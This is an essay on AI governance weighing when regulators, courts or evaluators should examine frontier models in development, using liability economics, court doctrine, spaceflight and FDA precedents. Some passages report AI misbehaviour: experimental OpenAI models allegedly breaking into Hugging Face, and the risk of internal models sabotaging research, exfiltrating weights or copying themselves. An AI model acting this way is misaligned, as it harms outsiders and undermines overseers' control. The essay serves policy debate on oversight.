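# When Oversight Bodies Should Step In on AI Systems Still in Development

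## The stages of AI development and what it means to step in

AI developers work on a large model for months before the public can use it, and they keep changing it afterwards. At any point, an oversight body, such as a regulator, government testing institute, court or independent evaluator, can ask about the model, test it or try to halt the work. People disagree about when it should do so, especially for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. If the developer says the model is unfinished, the oversight body can wait, but people may then be harmed by a system that no outsider has examined. Or it can examine the model while the developer is still changing it, but it might reach conclusions that no longer hold a month later.

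On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model so far, free for anyone to use. It did not publish a model card at the time, the safety report that developers usually release with a new model. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company regarded the release as "experimental", according to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI. After British lawmakers complained, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Fortune (2025) that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model and that it was keeping its public commitments. That may well be true, but "experimental" described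 Google's plans for a model that the public could already use.

The same word, "experimental", appears in a case where the public had no access to the models. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that its experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that every major AI laboratory faces it. Outsiders could not have learned from the label who was at risk in either case. They would have needed to know what exists at each stage of development and whom it can reach.

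### The stages

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into often overlapping steps, from data collection to updates after release. This section follows that sequence but treats internal deployment and release to partners as separate stages, because different people are exposed in each.

During planning, before a model exists, the developer has a budget (a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars), a design, a claim on computing power and a growing collection of data. Developers filter this data and can remove private or copyrighted material and examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Their work already affects the people whose words and pictures go into the data and the workers who label it. An oversight body that steps in at this stage can examine only the developer's intentions, such as how large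 the training run will be and how the resulting model will be safeguarded.

Pretraining turns the data into a base model. The developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Developers also save copies of a model at various points in training, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls snapshots. These copies can be tested before training ends, though base models are awkward to test. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI's outside experts had trouble getting the base version of GPT-4 to show the behaviour they were looking for. A base model puts few people outside the company at risk unless someone steals its weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model.

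In post-training, the developer makes the base model useful. It may train the model further on chosen examples, or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers typically alternate between these techniques and tests until the results meet their specifications. The developer decides when the model is finished, since no physical event marks the end of post-training. Meanwhile, several versions exist side by side. OpenAI had an early GPT-4 with minimal safety measures and a much safer launch version, and Anthropic kept a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview with no safeguards. The number of people at risk can rise sharply at this stage, because developers test models by letting them run code and operate other software. If the barrier around a test fails, the model can reach outsiders, as happened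 with Hugging Face.

Internal deployment begins when staff use the model for real work, such as writing the company's code or helping to build the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The risks can still extend outside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the weights themselves. It names three kinds of harm that a misbehaving model or a malicious employee could cause: sabotage of the company's research, catastrophic misuse such as a large cyberattack, and copying of the weights outside the company. Sabotage might go unnoticed for a long time, and its effects could pass into later models that the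 public uses.

This stage can last for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023, after what the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes as six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Delaney and colleagues count this as roughly six months of internal use. But the report describes a period of testing and repair, so it is better evidence of how long OpenAI had a working model than of how much its staff relied on it. The dates for Mythos Preview are firmer. Anthropic made an early version available for widespread internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced the model exactly six weeks later, on 7 April. Six weeks is a minimum, since smaller groups may have used earlier snapshots.

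It is hard to say whether the period is growing shorter. Delaney and colleagues think it has, citing GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks, but they grant that OpenAI may have been testing the model for longer. More recent reporting suggests that for some models the period may never end. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, found that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside them are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had already noted that a company might use a model internally for its whole life. He considers it unsettled whether the EU's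 law covers such a model, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that it does not.

A developer may next release the model to selected partners. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The partners could use it to repair those flaws, but everyone who ran the same software then depended on them to keep it from attackers.

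Public release exposes the general public to the model, and the method of release affects how much control the developer keeps. A developer that offers the model through an app or programming interface can still change it or switch it off, but one that publishes the weights for download cannot recall the copies.

Developers keep updating a system after release, for as long as it is in service. They fine-tune the model, add tools and connect it to new databases without repeating the pretraining. The system an oversight body examined at release may therefore differ from the one people are using six months later, and a body that waits for the final version might not act until the developer withdraws the system.

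### Forms of stepping in

"Stepping in" can mean anything from asking a question to ending a project. Its forms, from least to most restrictive of what the developer may do next, are notification, demand for information, evaluation, audit, hold and prohibition.

With notification, the developer continues its work but tells the oversight body that a model exists, that a training run is about to start or that something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The timing of reports matters even here. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) favours reports on a fixed schedule, for instance every three months, over reports that accompany each model's release, because a company could otherwise leave out internal uses unconnected with any particular release, such as continuing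 research.

A demand for information is stronger because the oversight body chooses the questions. Before suing OpenAI, California's attorney general sent it subpoenas about incidents during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the state got back little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. This is one side's account of an ongoing dispute, but it illustrates a limit of such demands. The developer holds the records, and the oversight body may not know what is missing.

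Evaluations and audits get round that limit by letting outsiders look for themselves. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about a risky internal model into means (what the model is capable of), motive (whether it tends to misbehave) and opportunity (what its permissions and the monitoring around it would let it do). An evaluation tests the model, so it mainly provides evidence about means and motive. Judging opportunity requires inspecting access rights, logs and security procedures, which is done in an audit, an outside check of the developer's claims, practices and records. Either can be shallow if the developer grants little access. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, test several early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself and acquire resources, but the group could not fine-tune the model and did not see the version released to the public.

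A hold suspends a stage until someone resolves a stated concern, while a prohibition rules the stage out without setting a condition for lifting it. Developers have imposed versions of both on themselves. Before it opened Mythos Preview to its staff at large, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check whether the model might damage the company's own systems, the first time it had done so before internal use. Its spokesperson told Mills that it later delayed the pretraining of another model to improve security. Its refusal to make Mythos Preview generally available comes close to a prohibition on one stage. Some insiders want to go further and stop training new models altogether. If an oversight body imposes the measure instead, the developer cannot lift it simply by changing its mind.

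Which measure to use and when to use it are separate choices, though arguments about "early intervention" often conflate them. Someone who thinks it absurd to prohibit a model during planning can still want to be told about it then. An oversight body could require notice of a large training run before it starts, evaluate snapshots during post-training, audit the company once internal deployment begins, and reserve holds for cases where the results are bad. Weak measures taken early also produce the evidence needed for a strong measure later. But using weak measures early is only a default. If a model could do irreversible damage during its first week of internal use, a hold at release would be too late to prevent it.

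### The Collingridge dilemma and the two errors

The standard explanation of why overseers can't simply act as early as possible or wait for the facts comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument that while a technology is young and still controllable, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates this as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. The effects of a technology become evident as people deploy it, scale it up and build social and economic life around it, and those same developments make it hard to change.

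For a frontier model, the first half means that nobody can test a model before it exists, and that tests of an early snapshot may be misleading. The second half means that after release, an oversight body has to deal with customers, products, money already spent and possibly downloaded copies. Both are empirical claims, and either might be false for a particular system.

Collingridge was writing about whole technologies, whereas a model is one item in a series. An oversight body may therefore know a great deal about the last model even if it knows nothing about the next one. Genus and Stirling make a similar point about the first half of his dilemma, arguing that the knowledge that prevents big mistakes may concern a class of similar decisions, even when nobody yet has working knowledge of the technology. The second half also changes with scale, because a company can withdraw a single model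 from its service in an afternoon, but an economy that has come to depend on such models cannot give them up so quickly.

Collingridge responded to the dilemma by recommending decisions that people can correct later, which means keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments. Applied to timing, his advice favours measures that an oversight body can undo, such as a reporting duty or a short hold. It is also a reason to look hardest at steps that a developer cannot undo, and the clearest example is publishing the weights.

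The dilemma leaves an oversight body open to two errors. It acts too early if it imposes a measure that the available evidence cannot support, when waiting would have done little harm. This may delay a useful project for nothing, or produce a rule that fits the unfinished model but not the finished one. Bengio and colleagues, who write of an "evidence dilemma", add that early action can entrench measures that do not work. The body acts too late if it could have obtained enough evidence to justify acting before the harm happened or the remedy became much more expensive. How bad each error is depends on the form of the measure. A needless request for notice wastes some staff time, while a needless prohibition may destroy the project. A late request for notice can be as useless as none.

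People weigh these errors differently and take four main positions on when an oversight body should step in. Some would wait until people are using a system, because only then can anyone observe its effects. Others want an outside examination before the model leaves the developer, when the system is complete but the public is not yet exposed to it. A third group would begin during training and internal deployment. Toh (2026) takes this position in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, writing that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. A fourth group would have the oversight body follow the developer's own timetable and examine a model at the points where the company has planned to stop and decide.

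## The case for waiting until a system is in use

People who want an oversight body to wait until a system is in use argue that nobody can tell which harms will matter before then. They can hold this view without believing that the system is safe. Anyone who writes rules earlier has to guess, and rules based on guesses are hard to repeal once they become law. Meanwhile, the developer already has a reason to be careful, because people harmed by the system can sue.

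### Permissionless innovation

The best-known version of this view comes from Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) begins by asking whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and launch something new, which he calls the permission question. The precautionary principle, as he defines it, requires them to get approval and to prove that the invention will do no harm. Permissionless innovation instead lets them go ahead by default, and society deals with any problems later. Thierer expects anyone who wants to stop an experiment in advance to justify doing so with a rigorous cost-benefit analysis.

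"Wisdom is born of experience," he writes, including the experience of making mistakes. If a regulator prevents the mistake, nobody learns from it. He also thinks that people adapt to new technology through habits, social norms and technical fixes that no official would have foreseen. A policy built around the worst case therefore prevents the best case too, and benefits that never come about are easy to overlook. Critics of slow drug approval make the same complaint about medicines that arrive too late.

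Thierer allows exceptions. Governments restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas, and he accepts precaution where harm would be highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He borrows the name "anti-catastrophe principle" for this narrower rule and thinks few technologies meet its conditions.

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, applied the view to frontier AI when the US government was reportedly considering official approval of new models. He argued that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable because its chemistry is fixed, whereas a language model's behaviour emerges from billions of parameters and a nearly infinite range of inputs and uses. Developers with full access to their own models still cannot eliminate hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, and Lyons doubted that officials could do better. He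 argued that official certificates would give a false sense of security and would be harder for start-ups to pay for than for large companies. He preferred litigation because each lawsuit would help to show which abilities, uses and design decisions actually hurt people, and industry standards could develop from the results.

Lyons offers Claude Mythos Preview as an example of the existing system of oversight working, since Anthropic found the danger and limited access without any government mandate. But Anthropic found it by testing the model before release. The episode shows that a developer can test early without being required to, but it is little evidence of what a less careful developer would do.

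Critics of early action later gained a better example. After Anthropic widened access to Mythos and another model, Fable, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic could find no practical way to comply except to shut both models down, and Fable stayed offline for weeks. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, complains that no one knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He objects more to arbitrary power than to early action, since his remedy is a statute that sets clear limits and covers only significant risks.

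Thierer similarly qualifies his own position on frontier models. In testimony to Congress, Thierer (2025) contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" one, and argued that states should police harmful uses of AI after the fact instead of regulating its development. But he also wanted the federal standards institute and its AI centre to oversee the safety and security of frontier models. In their essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe him as wanting government to do little more than enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself. That is a fair description of his general position, but it omits his exception for frontier models.

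### Liability in place of permission

If nobody has to approve a system in advance, its developer needs another reason to take care. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, can provide one, and the law already exists, which is a practical strength of the case for waiting. Steidler argues in *The Many AI Guardrails We Already Have and the Best Way Forward* that if Anthropic had released Mythos to the public, "legions of product liability attorneys" would have pursued the company, perhaps putting it out of business.

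The economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability controls risk better than safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run (Shavell 1983, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984).

One argument for liability is that a developer usually knows its own model better than a regulator does. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which compares the cost of each one with the damages it would expect to pay. Officials don't have to forecast the risks, but the developer does. If a model's dangers really are unknown unknowns, as Lyons says in arguing against certification, the developer cannot weigh them either, and that weakens the deterrent he would put in its place. On some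 risks the government may even know more than the developer. Thierer told Congress that federal officials have classified intelligence that could bear on AI safety.

Administrative cost also tends to favour liability, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. The other two factors favour regulation. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do, or that expects to escape a lawsuit, will spend too little on preventing that harm.

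Suppose an AI developer with $100 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $2 billion precaution would halve that risk.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the accident | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| Expected harm to society | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected liability of the firm | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

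The precaution would cost $2 billion and save society $5 billion. The firm would save only $0.5 billion, because it can lose no more than it owns, so it declines. In general, a precaution that costs *c* and cuts the probability of an accident by *d* is worth taking for society if *c* is less than *d* times the harm. A firm that considers only its own money takes the precaution if *c* is less than *d* times the harm or its assets, whichever is smaller. Here the firm would need more than $400 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth its cost. If it also expected only an even chance of being sued successfully, it would need more than $800 billion.

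In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that a regulator also fails to reduce risk by the right amount, because it lacks perfect information. He concludes that neither tool is necessarily better and that society generally does best to use both. For the timing of oversight, this means keeping both earlier checks and liability, even if the liability system is good or the checks are imperfect.

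Another difficulty is that harm depends partly on luck. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, consider a lender that uses an algorithm to approve loans. The number of borrowers who default depends on the algorithm but also on who applies and how the economy does, so a regulator who looks only at defaults may punish the lender for bad luck. They see more promise in rules about the trained algorithm, since a regulator can test it before the lender uses it. But they distinguish the stage a rule covers from when someone checks compliance. A regulator could set a standard for the trained algorithm and save money by checking it only if something goes wrong. Courts already do something similar in negligence cases, when they ask whether a company took reasonable care given what it could have known at the time.

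### Why courts wait for a final decision

American courts follow a similar rule when they review government agencies, usually waiting until an agency's decision is final. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and the result has legal consequences. Under the related doctrine of ripeness, courts decline to hear disputes that are still taking shape. *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967) requires a court to consider whether the issue is fit for decision and how much hardship waiting would cause the parties.

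These doctrines protect an agency's freedom to change its mind. If every draft could end up in court, officials would have reason to defend their early ideas or to stop writing them down. The doctrines also spare judges from deciding questions that may never arise. Both reasons apply to AI. A flaw that an outsider finds in a half-trained model may be one the developer was about to fix, and a developer that expects to be publicly judged on every intermediate version may run fewer candid tests.

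But the courts do not always wait. In *Abbott Laboratories* itself, drug companies challenged a labelling rule that the government had not yet enforced against anyone. The Court heard them because they would otherwise have had to pay for new labels at once or risk prosecution. On the same day, in *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner*, it turned away cosmetics makers who objected to an inspection rule, because nobody yet knew how the agency would use the rule and waiting would do the companies little harm. Courts can also issue a preliminary injunction, which stops someone from acting until the case is decided, if the plaintiff would otherwise be likely to suffer irreparable harm.

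A decision can also be final even if it might change later. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Corps had told a company that its land contained federally protected waters, then argued that this finding was not final because the Corps might revise it. The Court replied that agencies can often revise their decisions, and reviewed this one anyway. A developer that calls a widely used model "experimental" is in much the same position as the Corps. The comparison with the courts fails in one respect, because a draft regulation binds nobody until the agency adopts it, while an unfinished model can run code and, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, affect people outside the company.

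### The learning period in human spaceflight

In 2004 the US Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for eight years from proposing most rules for the safety of people on board private spacecraft. SpaceShipOne, built by the aerospace company Scaled Composites, had just made the first privately run human spaceflight, and Congress expected paying passengers to follow soon. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*, Congress did not want to stifle the new industry and chose to wait until there had been enough flights to show what rules the industry needed.

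The FAA could still protect people on the ground. It could also write a rule for those on board in response to a death, a serious injury or an event that had put them at high risk. Passengers give informed consent after the company tells them in writing about the dangers and the vehicle's safety record, and warns them that the government has not certified the vehicle.

Passenger flights began much later than Congress had expected. According to SpaceNews, a trade publication, Congress extended the period because there had been too few flights to base rules on. The period was originally due to end in 2012. A 2015 law moved the end date to October 2023, and later laws moved it to January 2025 and then to 1 January 2028, where it now stands. Even then, the FAA may only begin to propose rules. In 2023, it expected the process to take about five years, from setting up an advisory committee to publishing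 a final rule.

The period's one fatal accident came on 31 October 2014, during a test flight of SpaceShipTwo, which Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic. The craft had a "feather", a pair of tail booms that swung upwards to slow and steady it on re-entry. The co-pilot was supposed to unlock the feather at 1.4 times the speed of sound, but unlocked it at about 0.8. The forces on the tail then pushed the feather open, and the craft broke apart. The co-pilot died and the pilot was seriously injured.

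The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents, blamed Scaled Composites for failing to guard against a single human error. Its summary of findings, *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo*, also criticises the FAA, which had approved the test flights under an experimental permit. SpaceNews reported the details from the board's hearing. The company's engineers and pilots knew, at least informally, that unlocking the feather too early would be catastrophic, but the formal hazard analysis left it out and the FAA did not notice. FAA staff said that their managers had removed any questions for the company that did not concern public safety, and that they felt political pressure to finish within the legal limit of 120 days. In 2013 the FAA had also excused the company from some requirements on human and software error. Scientific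 American reported that the company had never asked for this waiver.

Both sides can use this case. After the accident, Virgin Galactic added a device to stop anyone unlocking the feather too early. The FAA had the power to write a new rule but did not, and the NTSB did not recommend one. An advocate of waiting can say that the company learned from the accident and fixed the fault, while the official review had provided little beyond formal approval. But people inside the company already knew of the danger, and a reviewer with the time and authority to ask about pilot error could have found it on paper before anyone died.

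Commercial human spaceflight has had too few flights to show whether the industry as a whole learned. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts 51 licensed or permitted missions by May 2025, most of them since 2021, with no passenger deaths. The loss of SpaceShipTwo was the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital flights, a rate of 2.78%, but with so few flights the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07% to 14%. NASA requires that the estimated risk of losing the crew on its commercial crew vehicles be no more than 1 in 270. A company would need about 800 flights without a loss to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that it met that standard. Although use reveals common faults quickly, measuring the risk of a rare one can therefore take decades.

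The period has also produced fewer shared standards than Congress hoped. The FAA's industry advisers called companies' use of published safety standards "minimal". In a 2023 review required by Congress, the research organisation RAND did not find that the ban had helped to develop standards or readiness for regulation, and it advised Congress to let the ban end. Companies were reluctant to share what they had learned because they feared helping competitors. They still unanimously supported keeping the learning period, and a SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage". The advisers thought the industry would be ready for regulation only once flights were routine, which "could take decades". Congress had asked for measures of readiness, but the FAA's measures had no targets, so nobody could say when the learning would be complete. An oversight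 body that chooses to wait should decide at the start what companies must report and what evidence would end the wait.

Spaceflight is also an imperfect test of the case for waiting, because Congress held back both safety rules and lawsuits. Passengers must sign waivers giving up claims against the company and the government. With both restricted, passengers were left to rely on informed consent and the companies' concern for their reputations. People affected by a frontier model may not have consented at all.

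### Where lawsuits come too late

Irreversible harm is the hardest case for a policy of waiting, and Thierer's exception is meant to cover it. But the exception requires a high probability of harm, so it would exclude the accident in the worked example, which has a probability of only 1% but an expected loss of $10 billion. The requirement that harm be immediate is also a problem, because a distant harm can require an early decision if preparing for it takes a long time. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that a few weeks' notice might have been enough for defenders to prepare for a model like Mythos, whereas vaccines and other protection against biological attack take far longer.

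Thierer replies that precaution can also harm people, because a measure against one risk can create others. Even *Radical Optionality*, which takes the danger of irreversible harm seriously, warns that strict rules could drive AI development to countries with less oversight. These are good arguments against broad prohibitions, but much weaker ones against requiring developers to notify an oversight body or allow a short test before they publish a model's weights, since either would be a small burden compared with a mistake that nobody can undo.

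Advocates of waiting can respond to the insolvency problem by pointing to reputation. Lyons thinks companies have strong commercial reasons to police themselves when the stakes are high, and Steidler's prediction that a reckless release might destroy Anthropic seems to support him. But if a smaller disaster would already ruin a company, the fear of ruin gives it no additional reason to prevent a larger one. In the worked example, the firm loses the same $100 billion whether it does $100 billion of harm or $1 trillion.

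Compulsory insurance would be a better answer. An insurer that covered the whole trillion dollars and charged only the expected loss would charge $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so the firm would spend the $2 billion on the precaution. But the insurer would need a trillion dollars, and it would have to inspect the firm's precautions before any accident, so early examination would still be necessary. Governments tend to cover some of the harm themselves instead, as in American spaceflight. Launch companies must be able to cover harm to third parties up to a limit set by the FAA. SpaceNews reports that the government pays claims above that limit, up to a much higher one, so the public bears much of the cost of the worst accidents.

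Courts could also award punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, when a small accident might easily have been a large one. This would make a company pay for its recklessness while it still had the money, but only if a small accident happened before a large one.

Liability is weaker when harm cannot be traced to a developer, even if the company is rich. A victim of fraud or a cyberattack may not know that the attacker used AI, let alone whose, and the effects of sabotage inside a laboratory can be just as hard to trace. If victims could trace only one in ten such accidents to the firm in the example, the precaution would save it only $50 million in expected damages. Advocates of waiting can answer that lawsuits force companies to hand over their records, and Thierer is open to new transparency requirements and tailored liability rules. But a court can obtain only records that exist, and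 a company that expects to be sued has little reason to keep evidence against itself. Someone therefore has to require the developer, before anything has gone wrong, to log what its models do.

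## The case for a review before release

Supporters of a review before release point out that a developer can't hide a product launch. Outsiders can't easily tell when post-training ends or when staff begin to rely on a model, but they can see when a developer has launched without a review. The model is also close to the version that people will use, so test results should mostly still hold. The developer has a reason to cooperate because it wants to start selling, so an oversight body that controls release can make it provide the evidence.

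The case is stronger for models whose weights can be downloaded. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online. Meta could not get them back. A review of such a model therefore has to come before the first copy leaves the company, even if that copy is going to a selected partner.

The value of a review before release depends on how much of the harm could be stopped afterwards. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would do $10 billion of harm. A month-long review would catch half of such flaws, but the delay would cost the developer and its customers $30 million. If nobody could stop the harm after release, the review would prevent $50 million of expected harm, which is worth the delay. But if the developer could switch the model off after a tenth of the harm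 had occurred, the review would prevent only $5 million, and it would be better to release the model and watch it closely. An oversight body should therefore weigh the cost of delay against only the harm that could not be stopped after release.

It isn't always clear when a model has been released. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" while anyone could use it, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners but not to the public. A law would have to define which of these counts as release, or developers would choose the label that avoided review. Drug regulators dealt with a similar problem sixty years ago.

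### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

A 1938 American law required a company to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could usually start selling the drug.

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The sedative had been on the German market since 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. She kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the deadline for a decision, and asked about British reports of nerve damage in long-term users. In November 1961, after doctors in Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, the German manufacturer took it off the market. The drug harmed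 more than 10,000 children worldwide. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

Kelsey's review kept thalidomide off the American market, but the drug still reached American patients. The 1938 law let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational use" without telling the FDA, so this use fell outside her review. Richardson-Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, and nearly 20,000 patients took them. The FDA later counted 17 affected children in the United States, some of whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

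Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which closed this gap by requiring companies to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people and, with some exceptions, to get the patients' consent. The law also ended automatic permission, so a company had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug, and it required proof from "adequate and well-controlled" studies that the drug worked. The requirement to prove that a drug worked had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry's prices and claims since 1959, and his weakened bill passed because of the scandal.

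### How a drug reaches the market

A company now begins by testing a compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then files an investigational new drug application, which contains the results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first human trial. The FDA has 30 days to respond. If it says nothing, the company may start the trial once an ethics board has approved it.

The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, which it can do if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the researchers lack the right qualifications, or if the application lacks enough information to judge the risk. For later trials, it can also object to a design that plainly could not answer the trial's question. The FDA must explain its reasons in writing, and once the company has answered all of them, the FDA has another 30 days to reply. It can also stop all or part of a trial already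 under way. *Investigational New Drug Applications* (Lapteva and Pariser, 2016) found that the FDA put about 9% of one year's applications on hold, so companies can usually begin on time.

The trials expose more people as the evidence improves. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and looks for side effects and tolerable doses. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. If a patient dies or nearly dies from an unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the company must tell the FDA within seven days. *Estimation of Clinical Trial Success Rates and Related Parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) puts the chance that a drug entering phase 1 will be approved at about 14%. Most failures therefore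 emerge before the final review.

The company then applies for FDA approval, which it needs before it can sell the drug. FDA staff analyse the trial data themselves and may inspect the factory. For a novel drug, the FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review, or within six if the drug could be a major improvement.

If the FDA does not respond, a company can start a drug trial but cannot sell the drug. This makes sense because a small trial exposes few people, all under medical supervision, while a sale may expose millions. A slow official should not be able to block a small trial by doing nothing. AI legislation could make the same distinction by giving regulators a short period to object before a limited trial and requiring approval before a developer publishes a model's weights.

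The FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval because even a large trial can miss rare reactions. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of producing a single case. Companies must keep reporting serious reactions once a drug is on sale, and the FDA can demand further studies, require new warnings or move to withdraw its approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 novel drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, or 32%, a new safety problem led to a withdrawal, a prominent warning or an official safety notice, though only three were withdrawn. The review before approval evidently caught most of the drugs that were too dangerous to sell, but it was much less reliable at identifying the dangers of the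 others.

### The cost of slow approval

The best-known attempt to measure the losses from the 1962 law is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient never sold before. American companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, he projected forward the earlier relationship between the number of new drugs and the size of the prescription drug market. This predicted roughly as many new drugs as before, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

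Peltzman then asked whether patients had gained better drugs in return. He reasoned that if many of the older drugs were useless, doctors would find out and stop prescribing them, so sales of drugs from before 1962 would fall faster than sales of later ones. He found little sign of this. He used demand for new drugs to estimate their value to patients, and concluded that the law's net cost was comparable to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

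Each step has drawn objections. The number of new drugs had been falling since about 1959, before the law existed. Counting new drugs also treats a minor variant of an old sedative as equal to a new antibiotic. And doctors may keep prescribing a useless drug for years, since many patients recover anyway. The FDA reviewed 3,443 products from before 1962 and found 1,051 ineffective, which supports this last objection.

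*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) tries to separate the law's effect from other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which had a strong drug industry and lighter rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would otherwise have fallen as much as the British one, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. That effect is large, though smaller than Peltzman's method implies.

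Later evidence suggests that a government can shorten the delay and keep the review. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, use the money to hire more reviewers, and work to deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe led to the loss of at most about 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. Still, setting a deadline without enough reviewers can clearly lead to hurried decisions.

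The right amount of caution also varies with the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. The usual statistical standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug. They calculated that the best limit would be roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, and below 2.5% for some less deadly conditions.

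These numbers do not apply directly to AI. Much of the burden of the 1962 law probably came from large trials to prove that drugs worked, and developers would not have to prove that a model was useful to pass a safety review. But a ten-month review might last longer than a frontier model is worth selling. A delay could also hold back safer software or medical research that depends on the model.

### What carries over to AI

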